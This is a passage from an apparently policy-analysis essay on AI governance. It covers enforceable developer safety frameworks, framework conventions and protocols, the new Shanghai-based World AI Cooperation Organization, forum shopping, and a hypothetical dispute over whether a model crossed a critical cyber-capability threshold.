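California's law makes a large developer's own framework enforceable and requires the framework to describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards. An ITU recommendation on benchmarks is still non-binding, but a developer covered by the law may have to explain why it ignored the recommendation.

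Making frameworks enforceable may also weaken them. If the Attorney General can sue a company over a promise, the company has a reason to promise less or to use vaguer wording. Zvi's impression that Anthropic takes its Californian document less seriously than another one is consistent with this, but it is one blogger's reading. Anthropic also dropped its pledge to pause less than two months after the Californian law took effect, though this may be unrelated to the law, since the new policy refers to competitors. Comparing several companies' frameworks before and after the law would provide better evidence.

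### General duties first, protocols later

With a framework convention, states plan from the start to move from soft to hard rules. They first ratify a treaty with general duties and basic institutions, such as a regular conference of the parties. The conference then negotiates protocols with more specific obligations, and each state decides whether to ratify them. Villalobos and Maas contrast this with a piecemeal approach, in which states conclude separate treaties on isolated issues without a continuing regime to connect them.

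The main attraction of a framework convention for AI is that states could join before agreeing on thresholds. The convention might start with duties to report serious incidents and share evaluation methods, and let a later protocol set the level at which a developer must stop. By then, officials would have met regularly and seen several years of shared test results. The Council of Europe's AI treaty is a framework convention in name, but its subject is human rights.

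Villalobos and Maas acknowledge that many framework conventions have been ineffective, so they want some specific obligations in the first treaty. How well a framework convention works depends a lot on whether the most important states want to follow it with a binding protocol. The ozone convention led to a protocol in two years. The UN climate convention of 1992 led to the Kyoto Protocol five years later, with binding targets for rich countries, but the United States never ratified it. A protocol on AI thresholds without the United States and China could be precise and legally binding and still cover very few frontier developers.

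The biosafety protocol was also a protocol to a framework convention, and its parties never settled how it related to trade law. An AI protocol that restricts the sale of dangerous models would probably affect trade, so its drafters would have to decide which treaty prevails. If they left two contradictory clauses in the preamble, the first serious dispute would probably be about which forum should hear it.

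### A new organisation in Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier. The founding members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian countries, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). The AI conference that opened in Shanghai on 17 July drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), but attending did not commit governments to anything.

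The World AI Cooperation Organization will be an independent intergovernmental body headquartered in Shanghai. It therefore has a firmer legal basis than the AI summits or the International Network, which rest on declarations, but that doesn't make its decisions binding. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) lists broad aims, such as making AI beneficial, safe and fair, and mentions no power to inspect developers, set thresholds or settle disputes. On Abbott's scales, the members may have accepted a legal obligation to belong to an organisation that can require little of them.

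China presents the organisation as a way to spread the benefits of AI. China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's view that the proposal reflects the aspirations of the Global South, and quotes no criticism of other forums. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. If the organisation mainly trains officials and widens access to models, it could complement the UN's dialogue and might do more for poorer members than the American-led forums have.

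The danger is greater with thresholds. None of the Shanghai organisation's founding members named by Reuters and Xinhua belongs to the International Network. If the Network's institutes concluded that a Chinese open-weight model was dangerous, China could ask the Shanghai organisation for guidelines that emphasised access to open models and treated the Network's test as one method among several. The United States could likewise seek guidelines that played down a test favoured by Shanghai if the results embarrassed an American company. Even without legal force, either text could give a developer an excuse to discount an unfavourable result.

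Political scientists use the term "forum shopping" for states choosing the forum that best suits their aims. Shaffer and Pollack list what states look for in a forum: its members, its voting rules, whether it can settle disputes, the subjects it covers, and which ministries attend. A government that wants to restrict a model might prefer a forum run by security officials, while one that wants to export it might prefer one run by trade or development ministries. Small countries can gain from competition between forums, which may offer them training or computing power in return for support. But following several negotiations at once requires staff that many small countries don't have.

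A single forum wouldn't remove the disagreement, and it would have less to govern if the United States or China stayed out. Overlapping forums may be necessary to have both countries in any forum at all. They do less harm if they share testing methods, because governments that disagree about what a result should mean can at least compare results.

### One suspected crossing in a divided system

An imaginary American developer rates its new model High for cyber capability on a scale like OpenAI's, one level below Critical. The British testing institute has access to the model under a voluntary agreement. In the institute's tests, the model finds and exploits unknown flaws in several well-protected systems without human help, and the institute suspects that the model has reached Critical. The developer plans to release it in the United States and Europe in three weeks.

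| Step | Who can take it | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Define the test | The developer sets its own threshold; the Network can suggest a method | "Several" systems may not be "many", and nobody can settle which word applies |
| Run the test | The developer; the institute, with permission; the European Commission, under its legal powers | A confidentiality agreement may stop the institute from passing on its results |
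| Decide the dispute | The Commission in the EU; a Californian court; US officials under export law | Each decides a different question |
| Impose the consequence | The Commission can restrict the model in the EU; California can seek a fine; the US Commerce Department can require a licence | The decision may come too late or apply in only one market |

The most serious problem is that a Californian court, the European Commission and American export officials could all read the institute's report carefully without any of them ruling on whether the model had crossed the threshold. The institute has evidence about what the model can do in its tests, but each of the three would decide a different question. The court would decide whether the developer had broken its own framework or misled the public, and an honest mistake about the rating might do neither. The Commission would ask whether the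 developer had adequately assessed and reduced its systemic risks under the Act, which it might have done even if the model had reached Critical. The export officials would consider national security and might not publish their reasoning.

China could ask about the model through the planned incident channel, but it would have no right to an answer. It could also raise the matter in the Shanghai body, of which the United States is not a member.

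The system depends on three hand-overs, from definition to test, from test to decision, and from decision to consequence. All three must work, so the system can be unreliable even when each hand-over is moderately reliable. If each works 80% of the time, independently of the others, all three work only about half the time (0.8³ is 51%). The system can also act on a false alarm, and outsiders still can't tell whether the June order against two Anthropic models was based on one.

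The institute also has to consider whether it will get access for its next test. The developer gave it access so that both could learn about the model. If the findings lead to a ban, other developers may refuse access or offer it only under stricter confidentiality terms. Food experts at Codex faced a related problem once exporters could use Codex limits in court, but they could still work from published studies, while an institute without access has much less evidence to work from.

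Two changes would make the hand-over safer without requiring an international body. A testing agreement could let the institute report severe findings to a named regulator despite any confidentiality clause. The regulator could state beforehand which test results would lead it to open an investigation, and whether the developer must delay release during it. Developers would probably accept the reporting clause more readily if their rivals had to sign it too, which a voluntary agreement can't guarantee.
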